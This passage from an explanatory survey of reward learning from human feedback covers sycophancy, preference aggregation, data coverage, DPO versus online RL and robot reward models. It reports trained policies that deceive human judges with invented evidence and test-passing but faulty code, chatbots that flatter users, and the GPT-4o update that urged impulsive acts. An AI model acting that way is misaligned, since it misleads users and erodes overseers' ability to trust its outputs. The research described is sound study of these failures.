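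The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers, giving them 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the policies' answers were right, but people approved them more often. The last two columns cover only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
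|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first case, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, yet passed the tests people wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but failed the first test a judge tried.

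The judges spent about as long on each answer as before, so lower effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The time limits probably made the effect larger, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. The programming reward was also deliberately designed to imitate weak checking.

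### Flattery

An AI system is sycophantic if it seeks people's approval in ways they would not want, for example by agreeing with a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in all five chatbots they tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

To see whether human labels encouraged sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 marked how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted people's choices on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most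 predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

The team also asked crowd-workers to choose between two responses to each of 266 common misconceptions. One response corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other agreed with it persuasively. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers did not hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so the experiment shows that people can be fooled more than it shows that they like agreement. The two problems need different remedies, since a fact-checking tool would not stop a labeller from preferring flattery.

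A small preference for agreement can have a large effect on a policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that light optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs whenever agreeing responses earn more reward on average than corrections. Suppose labellers prefer an agreeing answer 55% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.2. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training would then do so 65% of the time. If the starting model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little to amplify.

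Later evidence suggests that labellers' preference for agreement varies between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic data, labellers preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 for Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries.

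Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So whether labels reward flattery depends heavily on who gives them and what the developer asks. Even if labels rewarded only justified agreement, a reward model trained on them could learn to favour agreement in general.

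### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

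In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable responses. Unlike Sharma's crowd-workers, the users who give these ratings are the ones being flattered.

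Tests before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI measured that partly by their thumbs ratings, so the trial shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

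The episode is strong evidence that training can produce flattery on a large scale without the developer intending it. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings were the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a version of the model trained with the same changes but without the thumbs reward.

### What has helped

Clear instructions seem to help most when the question is narrow. *AlignDiff* credits its detailed guidelines for some of the high agreement on simple attributes. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another approach, in which labellers judge a response against one written rule at a time. The low agreement gap in Community Alignment is also encouraging, but that dataset differs from the others in its annotators, prompts and responses too, so the instructions may not be the cause.

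Developers can also check how stable each labeller's judgements are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items in later sessions, rewording others and randomising the order of responses. These checks would identify careless answers and sensitivity to wording, but not a bias that a labeller applies consistently.

Trained raters give different answers from the general public. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), highly educated in-house annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 64% of 209 items, while annotators hired from the general public agreed on 44%. Each item had three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%. But agreeing with GPT-4 doesn't make a rater right, and the experienced readers whom Wen and colleagues hired still made wrong judgements.

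The most direct response to raters' limited skill is to help them check answers. A second model can criticise an answer, write tests for a program, or argue the other side in a debate. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. Automatic checks avoid the problem in much of mathematics and code, but not in open-ended advice, where flattery does the most harm.

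Language model judges can themselves introduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading rubrics, then trained a small Llama model on the scores. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the rubrics emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

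Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the labels. Their method lowers the reward for responses that agree with a user's false belief, by just enough to keep training from making such agreement more common. The developer must be able to tell which beliefs are false, and the method does not remove any sycophancy the model had before this training.

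## When people disagree

Labellers can disagree without anyone making a mistake. For example, one user wants a formal answer and another a casual one, or one family needs help paying for college and another does not. Fitting a single reward function to the labellers' pooled comparisons amounts to holding a vote under a rule that the developer may never have considered.

### A slight majority and a strong minority

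Suppose 51% of people slightly prefer answer A to answer B and would gain 1 from getting it, while 49% strongly prefer B and would gain 10. Giving everyone A brings an average benefit of 0.51 (0.51 × 1), while giving everyone B brings 4.9 (0.49 × 10). But the comparisons show only that A won 51% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of 0.04 in A's favour, and best-of-n then picks A over B every time. Many developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair, which also hides how close the vote was, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

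The example assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. If they instead choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their gains as the reward gaps, those who slightly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the others almost never do. A then wins 37% of comparisons, so the fitted reward favours B. Random mistakes help here too, but only while one side has a weak preference. If the 51% gained 5 from A, they would pick it more than 99% of the time and A would win again, although B would still bring more benefit on average (4.9 against 2.55). Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that when each person gives only one comparison, no method can avoid such losses in every population.

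### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions the labeller received. They prove that, with hidden context, standard fitting ranks responses by how often people would prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a reward function that can give any response any score.

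The proof is short. When the loss is at its lowest, the upward and downward nudges on each response's reward cancel out. Without a penalty on large rewards, this means that for every response y,

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z)

where both averages run over the alternatives z. The left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual win rate. Because the left side rises with r(y), a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward.

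An answer's average win rate depends on which other answers the developer compares it with. Suppose the developer adds answer C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B. Now 51% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
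| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B now gets the highest reward, although a majority still prefers A to each of the others. B would win even if the 51% were the ones who felt strongly, so that A had both majority support and the higher average benefit. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so chance in sampling can affect which answer wins. One remedy gives near-duplicates less weight in the loss, but the developer then has to define how similar two responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

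If the developer kept only the majority verdict on each pair, A would return to first place, because answers would be ranked by how many pairs they win. A's supporters could also put it back in first place by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average win rate to 49%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers can have an incentive to lie like this whenever a developer pools their comparisons.

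### When win rates match average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking responses by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average utility, the economists' term for an outcome's value to a person, if hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution for every response. This would be the case if labellers were equally unreliable about everything.

The two rankings can differ when hidden context matters more for some responses than for others. In one hypothetical case, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though the minority who need the grant lose far more than the majority gain.

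The win rate misses this because it replaces each person's utility with a rank. A response counts for more when the person prefers it to more of the alternatives, whether the difference is slight or determines if they can afford college. Regression on ratings would recover the average utility if everyone reported their utility on the same scale. But average utility is not always the better target. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and win rates limit those people's influence.

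### Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset

Hidden context can also come from the developer. In Anthropic's public preference data, some labellers chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of comparisons gets no information about which criterion each labeller used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with labellers about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

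| Reward model | Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, standard score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The version in the table gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A simpler version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and fits them with

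P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. The spread s represents disagreement, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

These models detected the conflict without being given any information about it. In the simpler version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when all the training labels were about helpfulness, 77% when they were all about harmlessness, and 53% when the training data combined the two.

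The cautious score is the 1st percentile of the scores the model predicts for a response. It is low for an answer that is very good by one standard and very bad by another, such as a detailed guide to cutting down a stop sign. All of the improvement comes from using this score. Without it, the distributional model preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested only the scores and did not train a policy on them.

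A cautious score can also penalise answers that a minority badly needs. Predicted scores for Pell Grant information would vary widely because a few students value it highly. The simpler version treats the range as symmetric, so it would score the information as if it badly harmed other students, when it only mildly bores them.

The spread is also hard to estimate. If people split evenly between A and B, the formula fits exactly with equal means and any spread, so the spread has to be estimated from other pairs. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one divided into halves with strong, opposite preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough.

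### Rewards for individuals and groups

If a dataset records who made each judgement, the developer can fit a different reward function for each person. Few people supply enough comparisons to train a whole network, so most methods share parameters between users. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses one that gives user u the reward

r_u(x, y) = w₁v₁(x, y) + w₂v₂(x, y) + … + w_K v_K(x, y)

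The method learns the K basis rewards v from everyone's comparisons, and only the weights w differ between users. Training a separate policy for each person would take a lot of compute, but *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) notes that best-of-n can apply each user's reward function to one shared policy.

How much personal rewards help depends on how much people disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the judgements of the five most active labellers in the Reddit summary data. At least one dissented on 49% of pairs, but the majority verdict matched each labeller's own choices 81–87% of the time, so personal rewards could add little. In a dataset with eight simulated users, the match ranged from 33% to 93%, so the majority vote matched some users' choices less often than a coin toss would.

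Dong and colleagues compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets. A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and the best shared method improved on it by up to 6%. But personalisation lowered scores on general safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. The methods used 30 to 300 comparisons from each new user, probably far more than most chatbot users would provide.

Rewards for groups need less data from each person, but they hide disagreement within the group, and the developer has to decide who belongs together. Instead of defining groups, Halpern and colleagues fit a small set of reward models so that, for each pair of answers, the share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of people who preferred it. In the example with A and B, about half of the models would score A higher and the rest would score B higher. The developer still has to decide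 which model to use for a given user, or whether to show several answers.

Personal reward functions might also teach a policy to flatter. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) argues that they could serve people with minority views better but also reinforce what users already believe. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that chatbots given a stored profile of the user tended to agree with that user more, although GPT 5.1 did not. This is indirect evidence for the concern, because the profiles were part of the chatbots' input and the experiment did not test personal reward functions.

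### Choosing a voting rule

A developer who wants one policy for everyone can choose the voting rule deliberately. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, judge such rules by the conditions they satisfy. One of the weakest conditions is unanimity, which requires A to rank above B if everyone prefers A to B. The Borda count satisfies unanimity, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. One set of weights has to fit every comparison, so the best overall fit may rank B above A even when everyone prefers A.

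Ge and colleagues designed a rule for learning rewards that are weighted sums of features. The rule respects unanimous preferences, and it reproduces the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form a consistent ranking that such a reward can represent. Their proof shows that standard fitting can fail, but not how often it does, and both the proof and the rule assume that everyone gives a complete ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method that also handles partial preferences and violates the unanimity and majority conditions less often than Bradley–Terry fitting, but it too works only for weighted sums of features.

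Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to give responses that people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy, without assigning each response a reward. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the policy chooses randomly among the responses in it, so a user who asks the same question twice may get different answers.

Nash learning doesn't solve the problem of preference strength, however. If everyone in the original example chooses without error, Nash learning gives everyone A, because the majority prefers A. But Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee when people choose with some randomness. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses A over B with probability σ(k × the difference in utility). For large k, Nash learning always achieves at least about 2/k of the highest possible average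 utility. Standard RLHF can fall to about 1/k even without a KL limit, and with a KL limit its worst case can shrink exponentially as k grows. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't show how the methods compare on a typical one.

Lambert points to the impossibility theorems of social choice, which show that no voting rule can meet every fairness criterion at once.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

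When users say what kind of answer they want, their preference is no longer hidden, and a single reward function could in principle serve everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether current reward models can do this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The models then wrote a prompt to suit each response. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition and another is a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop.

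Zhou and Li tested how often 24 reward models picked the matching response out of four. The best, a large language model called Qwen3-235B that ranked all four responses at once, did so 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A reward model with a scalar head and 8 billion parameters scored 49.16% and was much more stable. When the researchers reworded the prompts without changing the preference, the smaller model ranked the four responses identically across all three wordings 57.95% of the time, compared with 16.34% for Qwen3-235B.

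These results suggest that current reward models rely too much on general quality and adapt poorly to what a particular user asks for. Learning about each user would not be enough to fix this, because a reward model also has to use that information when it scores responses. But RMGAP covers only differences of style, in English, and leaves out conflicts over values or culture. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, so real users' requests might be easier or harder to match. The researchers also did not train policies on these rewards.

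RMGAP also doesn't test whether a reward model can infer an unstated preference. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with real users' past questions. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains one response that meets a user's personal criteria and one designed to avoid them. Without any information about the user, the best reward model chose correctly up to 75.94% of the time, depending on the subject. It could do so partly because personal criteria overlap with general quality. Human raters also scored the responses that avoided the criteria 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale.

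Adding the user's past questions to the input made general reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. Reward models designed for personalisation scored at most 67.6%. However, Ma and colleagues had to adapt them to a dataset with only one test question per user, so the comparison may understate how accurate they would be with more feedback from each person.

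## Behaviour the judgements do not cover

People judge only a tiny share of what a policy can do. A reward model for summaries might learn from 65,000 comparisons, but it has to score any text the policy can write, including texts unlike anything a labeller has read. Coverage is the extent to which the judged behaviour includes the behaviour the reward model will have to score. Where coverage is poor, a reward model can be badly wrong even if every labeller is careful, people want the same things, and the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices exactly.

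### One lucky win

Suppose a policy can give three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times and A wins 731 times, so the fitted reward gap is 1.0, which is correct. They compare C with B only once, and C wins, which has a 27% chance of happening under the Bradley–Terry model.

Standard fitting uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Because C won its only comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so the best fit gives C an infinite reward. In practice, the usual limits on training keep the reward finite, but C's reward can still end up above A's.

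Held-out accuracy barely changes. If the held-out comparisons contain the same mix of pairs, about one in 1,000 involves C. The model gets 27% of those right instead of 73%, which lowers its overall accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points. But best-of-n picks C whenever it is among the candidates.

The danger grows with the number of rarely judged responses. With ten responses like C, each compared with B once, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.731¹⁰, or about 96%. An optimiser that searches for the highest score will find it. A few more comparisons of the neglected responses would make this much less likely, because a response has to beat B in more than 73.1% of its comparisons to outscore A.

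| Comparisons of each neglected response with B | Chance that a given one outscores A | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.7% |

Comparing each of ten responses ten times takes 100 comparisons, a tenth of the number the labellers made between A and B. Another 100 comparisons of A with B would not have helped.

In a real reward model, one network scores every response, so C may score low because it resembles responses that people have rejected. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which such generalisation works well. People never judge the best of three responses, but the responses lie on a line, as answers of 50, 100 and 150 words might. If all three start out equally likely and training favours 100 words over 50 by one unit of log-odds, their probabilities become 9%,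 24% and 67%. Both judged responses become less likely, while the unjudged one doubles in probability. This is the right outcome if people want 150 words, but if they want 100, the policy now favours answers that are too long.

### When more data does not help

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that maximum likelihood can keep producing a bad policy no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. Their example has four responses whose reward is a weighted sum of features. For illustration, an invented statistic might subtract 1 point and a clear heading might add 0.1.

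| Response | True reward |
|---|---|
| Invented statistic and heading | −0.9 |
| Invented statistic only | −1 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Heading only | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between the two responses with an invented statistic, so they show only how much a heading is worth. The remaining comparison is between the response with just the statistic and the one with neither feature. The response with the statistic wins 27% of the time. When it does, the statistic's fitted weight is positive, and the policy gives a response with an invented statistic, which loses at least 1 point. Averaged over the labellers' possible choices, the expected loss is at least 0.1 points for any number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights, so the fitted reward is finite here, but the statistic's weight still has the wrong sign.

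Their remedy is pessimism, which scores a response by a cautious lower estimate of its reward instead of the best guess. For a single prompt, the score is

θ̂·(φ − v) − c √[(φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v)]

Here φ is the response's list of features, θ̂ is the list of fitted weights, and v is the feature list of a reference response. Σ measures how much the compared responses differed in each feature, and c is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. For a feature that is either present or absent, as in this example, the amount subtracted is c divided by the square root of the share of comparisons in which the two responses differed in that feature.

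With 10,000 comparisons, nearly all the pairs differ in the heading, so the deduction for a heading is about c. Only one pair differs in the invented statistic, so the deduction for that is 100c. As more comparisons of the same kind arrive, the deduction for the heading shrinks towards zero, while the deduction for the statistic does not change. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss falls in proportion to 1/√n. The policy ends up choosing the response with only a heading. No labeller saw that response, but the comparisons cover it because they establish what a heading is worth.

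The method needs a reference response because comparisons reveal only differences between responses. Without one, it would subtract a huge amount from every response's score for any feature they all share. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

Choosing responses by a pessimistic estimate of their reward would also have avoided C. One simple estimate of this kind, taking B as the reference, is the lowest reward at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still happen 5% of the time. This is 0.88 for A and −2.9 for C. But a response D with a true reward of 2 that had won its only comparison with B would also get −2.9. Choosing this way therefore rejects excellent responses that people have rarely judged, along with bad ones that got lucky.

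The formula is also hard to apply to modern reward models because it assumes fixed features, while training usually changes the whole network. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and when the reward is not a weighted sum, their error bound includes a term that more data does not remove. Developers instead use substitutes such as the KL penalty or a cautious score from several reward models. The cautious score that Siththaranjan and colleagues used on jailbreaks differs from these because it responds to disagreement between people, which can remain after any amount of data.

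### Covering every policy or one good policy

Theorists usually measure coverage with a ratio, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain in a survey of learning from fixed datasets. For a policy π and a training distribution μ, the coverage coefficient is

C = the largest value of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y

If C is 50, no response is more than 50 times as common in the policy's output as in the judged data. An average squared error of 0.01 on the training distribution can then grow to at most 0.5 on the policy's output. If the policy gives a response that could never have appeared in the data, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

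When the judged responses come from the policy itself, best-of-n has a coefficient of at most n, because drawing n responses makes any response at most n times as likely to appear. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and small changes to each token's probability multiply. If training makes every token of a 100-token response 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 13,800 times as likely.

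Errors can be small even when the coefficient is large. The response with only a heading never appeared in the data, so its ratio is infinite, yet the comparisons determined its reward well. Jiang and Xie describe finer measures for such cases, which depend only on whether the data cover the features involved in the policy's behaviour.

All-policy coverage requires a moderate coefficient for every policy that training might produce, including terrible ones, while single-policy coverage requires it for just one good policy. The 1,000 comparisons of A with B cover the policy that always answers A but hardly cover the policy that always answers C. These data are enough for a pessimistic learner, because they give good evidence for A and the learner avoids C when evidence about it is poor. A maximum likelihood learner also needs good data on C, because it avoids C only if the data show that C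 is bad.

All-policy coverage is impractical for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token responses, so at least one has a probability of no more than one in 2.5 billion. A policy that always gives that response has a coefficient of at least 2.5 billion. There are far more possible full-length answers.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

Song and colleagues use these ideas to distinguish DPO from online reinforcement learning, although researchers had often treated the two as equivalent. "Online" means that the policy generates new responses during training, which it does not do in DPO. Both methods learn from the same fixed set of human comparisons.

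DPO's loss depends only on the responses in its dataset. Suppose the dataset compares only A and B, and the comparisons show that A is better by 1 point. A and B each start with a probability of about 50%, a third response C starts with 0.1%, and β is 1. DPO fits the comparisons by making A 2.7 times as likely as B. A policy that gives A 73% of the time and B 27% does this, and it has exactly the same loss as a policy that gives A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7% and C 90%.

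Online reinforcement learning distinguishes these policies because it measures the KL penalty on what the policy generates. The policy that mostly answers C has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, and the other has about 0.1. If the reward model overrated C by enough, C's reward would still outweigh the penalty. Song and colleagues therefore assume that rewards stay within fixed limits, which developers often impose by clipping rewards.

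Under that assumption, Song and colleagues prove that online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting point, while DPO needs coverage of all policies. Without it, DPO can fit its training distribution almost perfectly and still produce a policy that scores arbitrarily badly once the KL penalty is included. The proof uses an extreme case, in which a response has a starting probability of exactly zero, whereas language models give every response some probability. In practice, though, DPO policies do drift further from the starting point.

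Even the weaker condition can be demanding. A KL divergence of 1 nat is small, but because it is an average, a policy can stay within it while raising a response from practically impossible to 1% of its output. Song and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism for single-policy coverage to be enough. They cite a method with explicit pessimism that needs only single-policy coverage, but it takes too much computation for language models.

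They also tested a compromise called HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses. On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. HyPO's win rate was still below that of ordinary reinforcement learning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, DPO lowered the score on a conversation benchmark from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. Unlike DPO, HyPO requires generating text throughout training.

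### Judging what the policy does now

Neither a KL penalty nor a stream of fresh responses gives the reward model new information about what people want, so people have to judge the new behaviour. The endless Pong rallies arose when Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training, so nobody judged the agent's later behaviour.

Gaps in what the clips covered can explain the rallies. A beginner at Pong loses points constantly and seldom wins one, so its clips probably contain many examples of what to avoid and few of what to aim for. According to the team, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. Careless labelling cannot be the cause, because a program that knew the true reward answered the queries. The amount of data was not the obvious problem either, since the test used 5,500 comparisons per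 game. The evidence is weaker on how often this happens, because the team averaged just three runs per game and says only that the rallies happened "sometimes".

In the full algorithm, people judge clips throughout training, but the rate of queries roughly halves each time the training time doubles. This provides enough early comparisons to get started and leaves some for behaviour that appears later. Human contractors did not keep to this schedule. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the contractors' uneven work had concentrated the labels on narrow stretches of behaviour, and that this was one reason human answers were often less useful than the program's on Atari games.

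Fresh comparisons are efficient because optimisation leads the policy to produce the rarely judged responses that the reward model has overrated, so labellers do not need to know in advance which ones they are. Once the policy starts giving C, labellers can compare C with A, and A wins 88% of the time. A single loss to A lowers C's fitted reward from infinity to 0.5, half a point below A's.

The policy may then switch to another overrated response, so one round of corrections is seldom enough except on easy tasks, such as the simple style changes that Ziegler and colleagues tried.

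The main drawback is that training has to wait for people, or people have to be available while it runs. A new behaviour may also harm someone, because someone has to experience it before anyone can judge it. Jiang and Xie point out that this risk matters little in a simulator but can have serious consequences for real patients or students, especially early on, when the system has learned least. Developers in these areas may have only old records to learn from.

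### Choosing which pairs to compare

If labellers' time is limited, the developer can try to ask only the most useful questions, an approach called active learning. The analysis by Zhu and colleagues suggests asking about the pair whose features differ in the way that earlier comparisons cover least. In their example, that would mean asking about the invented statistic rather than the heading again.

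Christiano and colleagues used a rougher guide, picking the one in ten candidate pairs of clips on which their reward networks disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. They describe disagreement as a crude approximation, and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. Networks may disagree most about strange clips that the agent will never produce again. They can also all make the same mistake about a pair, in which case the method never selects it for a person to compare.

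*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a method with careful estimates of uncertainty can ask unhelpful questions. The leading method at the time chose the question expected to provide the most information about the reward function's parameters, but some parameters hardly affect behaviour. For example, a robot that will only work indoors gains nothing from learning how much its owner dislikes rain.

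One method keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the answers so far. It picks the question whose answer should leave the remaining candidates most alike in what they imply, such as how they rank behaviour in the place where the robot will work. The candidates can still differ in ways that don't matter in practice.

They tested the method on tasks where the reward is learned in one setting and used in another, including one with a simulated feeding robot. In another test, they asked questions about comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary advice to learn a reward for writing quality that would carry over to a philosophy forum. The method was up to 85% better than the leading one at learning rewards that transferred to new settings.

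These results come from a favourable setting. A program answered the questions, correctly about 95% of the time, and the "quality" of a comment was a random weighting of measures such as reading level and sentiment. The developer also needs examples from the setting where the reward will apply. Above all, the method has to maintain many candidate reward functions at once, and Ellis and colleagues leave extending it to deep neural networks for later work.

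### Robots that have rarely seen failure

Most public robotics datasets consist of successful demonstrations, because developers train robots largely by imitation and so filter out the failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this makes robot reward models assign rewards that are far too high.

Three recent models watch a video of a robot, read its instructions and score its progress at each moment. ReWind learned from successful demonstrations and from artificial failures made by altering those demonstrations. GVL prompts GPT-5 to reason about the frames and score them. Dopamine is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) further trained to predict progress.

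In one test, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. In another, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate, and at least two of the models, GVL and ReWind, kept raising their scores during the spill, although both failures would be obvious to anyone watching.

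ReWind's training shows how this can happen. For a successful video with T frames, the target score at frame t is t/T, so the halfway point scores 0.5 and the end scores 1. If almost every video ends in success, a model can predict these targets well from how far along the task looks. Training does little to make it detect spills, because they hardly ever occur in the data. ReWind's artificial failures don't add spills, because a successful pour played backwards doesn't contain one.

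Tian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with human scores for real robots attempting the same tasks. On picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72–77% of pairs as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s on reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52–62% on using tools. The models did worst on tasks where success depends on how well the robot performs the action as well as where the object ends up.

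The researchers tested whether adding examples of failures to GVL's instructions would help. Written descriptions of what tends to go wrong made little difference, but adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. For the hardest tasks, GVL also needed moment-by-moment scores for the failed attempts, which raised accuracy by about 10%. Nobody had such scores, so the researchers asked GVL to generate ten versions and kept one that agreed with the human preference between two attempts.

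This evidence is suggestive but limited. The examples given to GVL came from the same tasks as the test, so they hinted at which mistakes to look for. The study also did not retrain any of the three models, so it is unclear how much of their over-generosity comes from a lack of failure examples and how much from other differences between them.

### Adding failures to the training data

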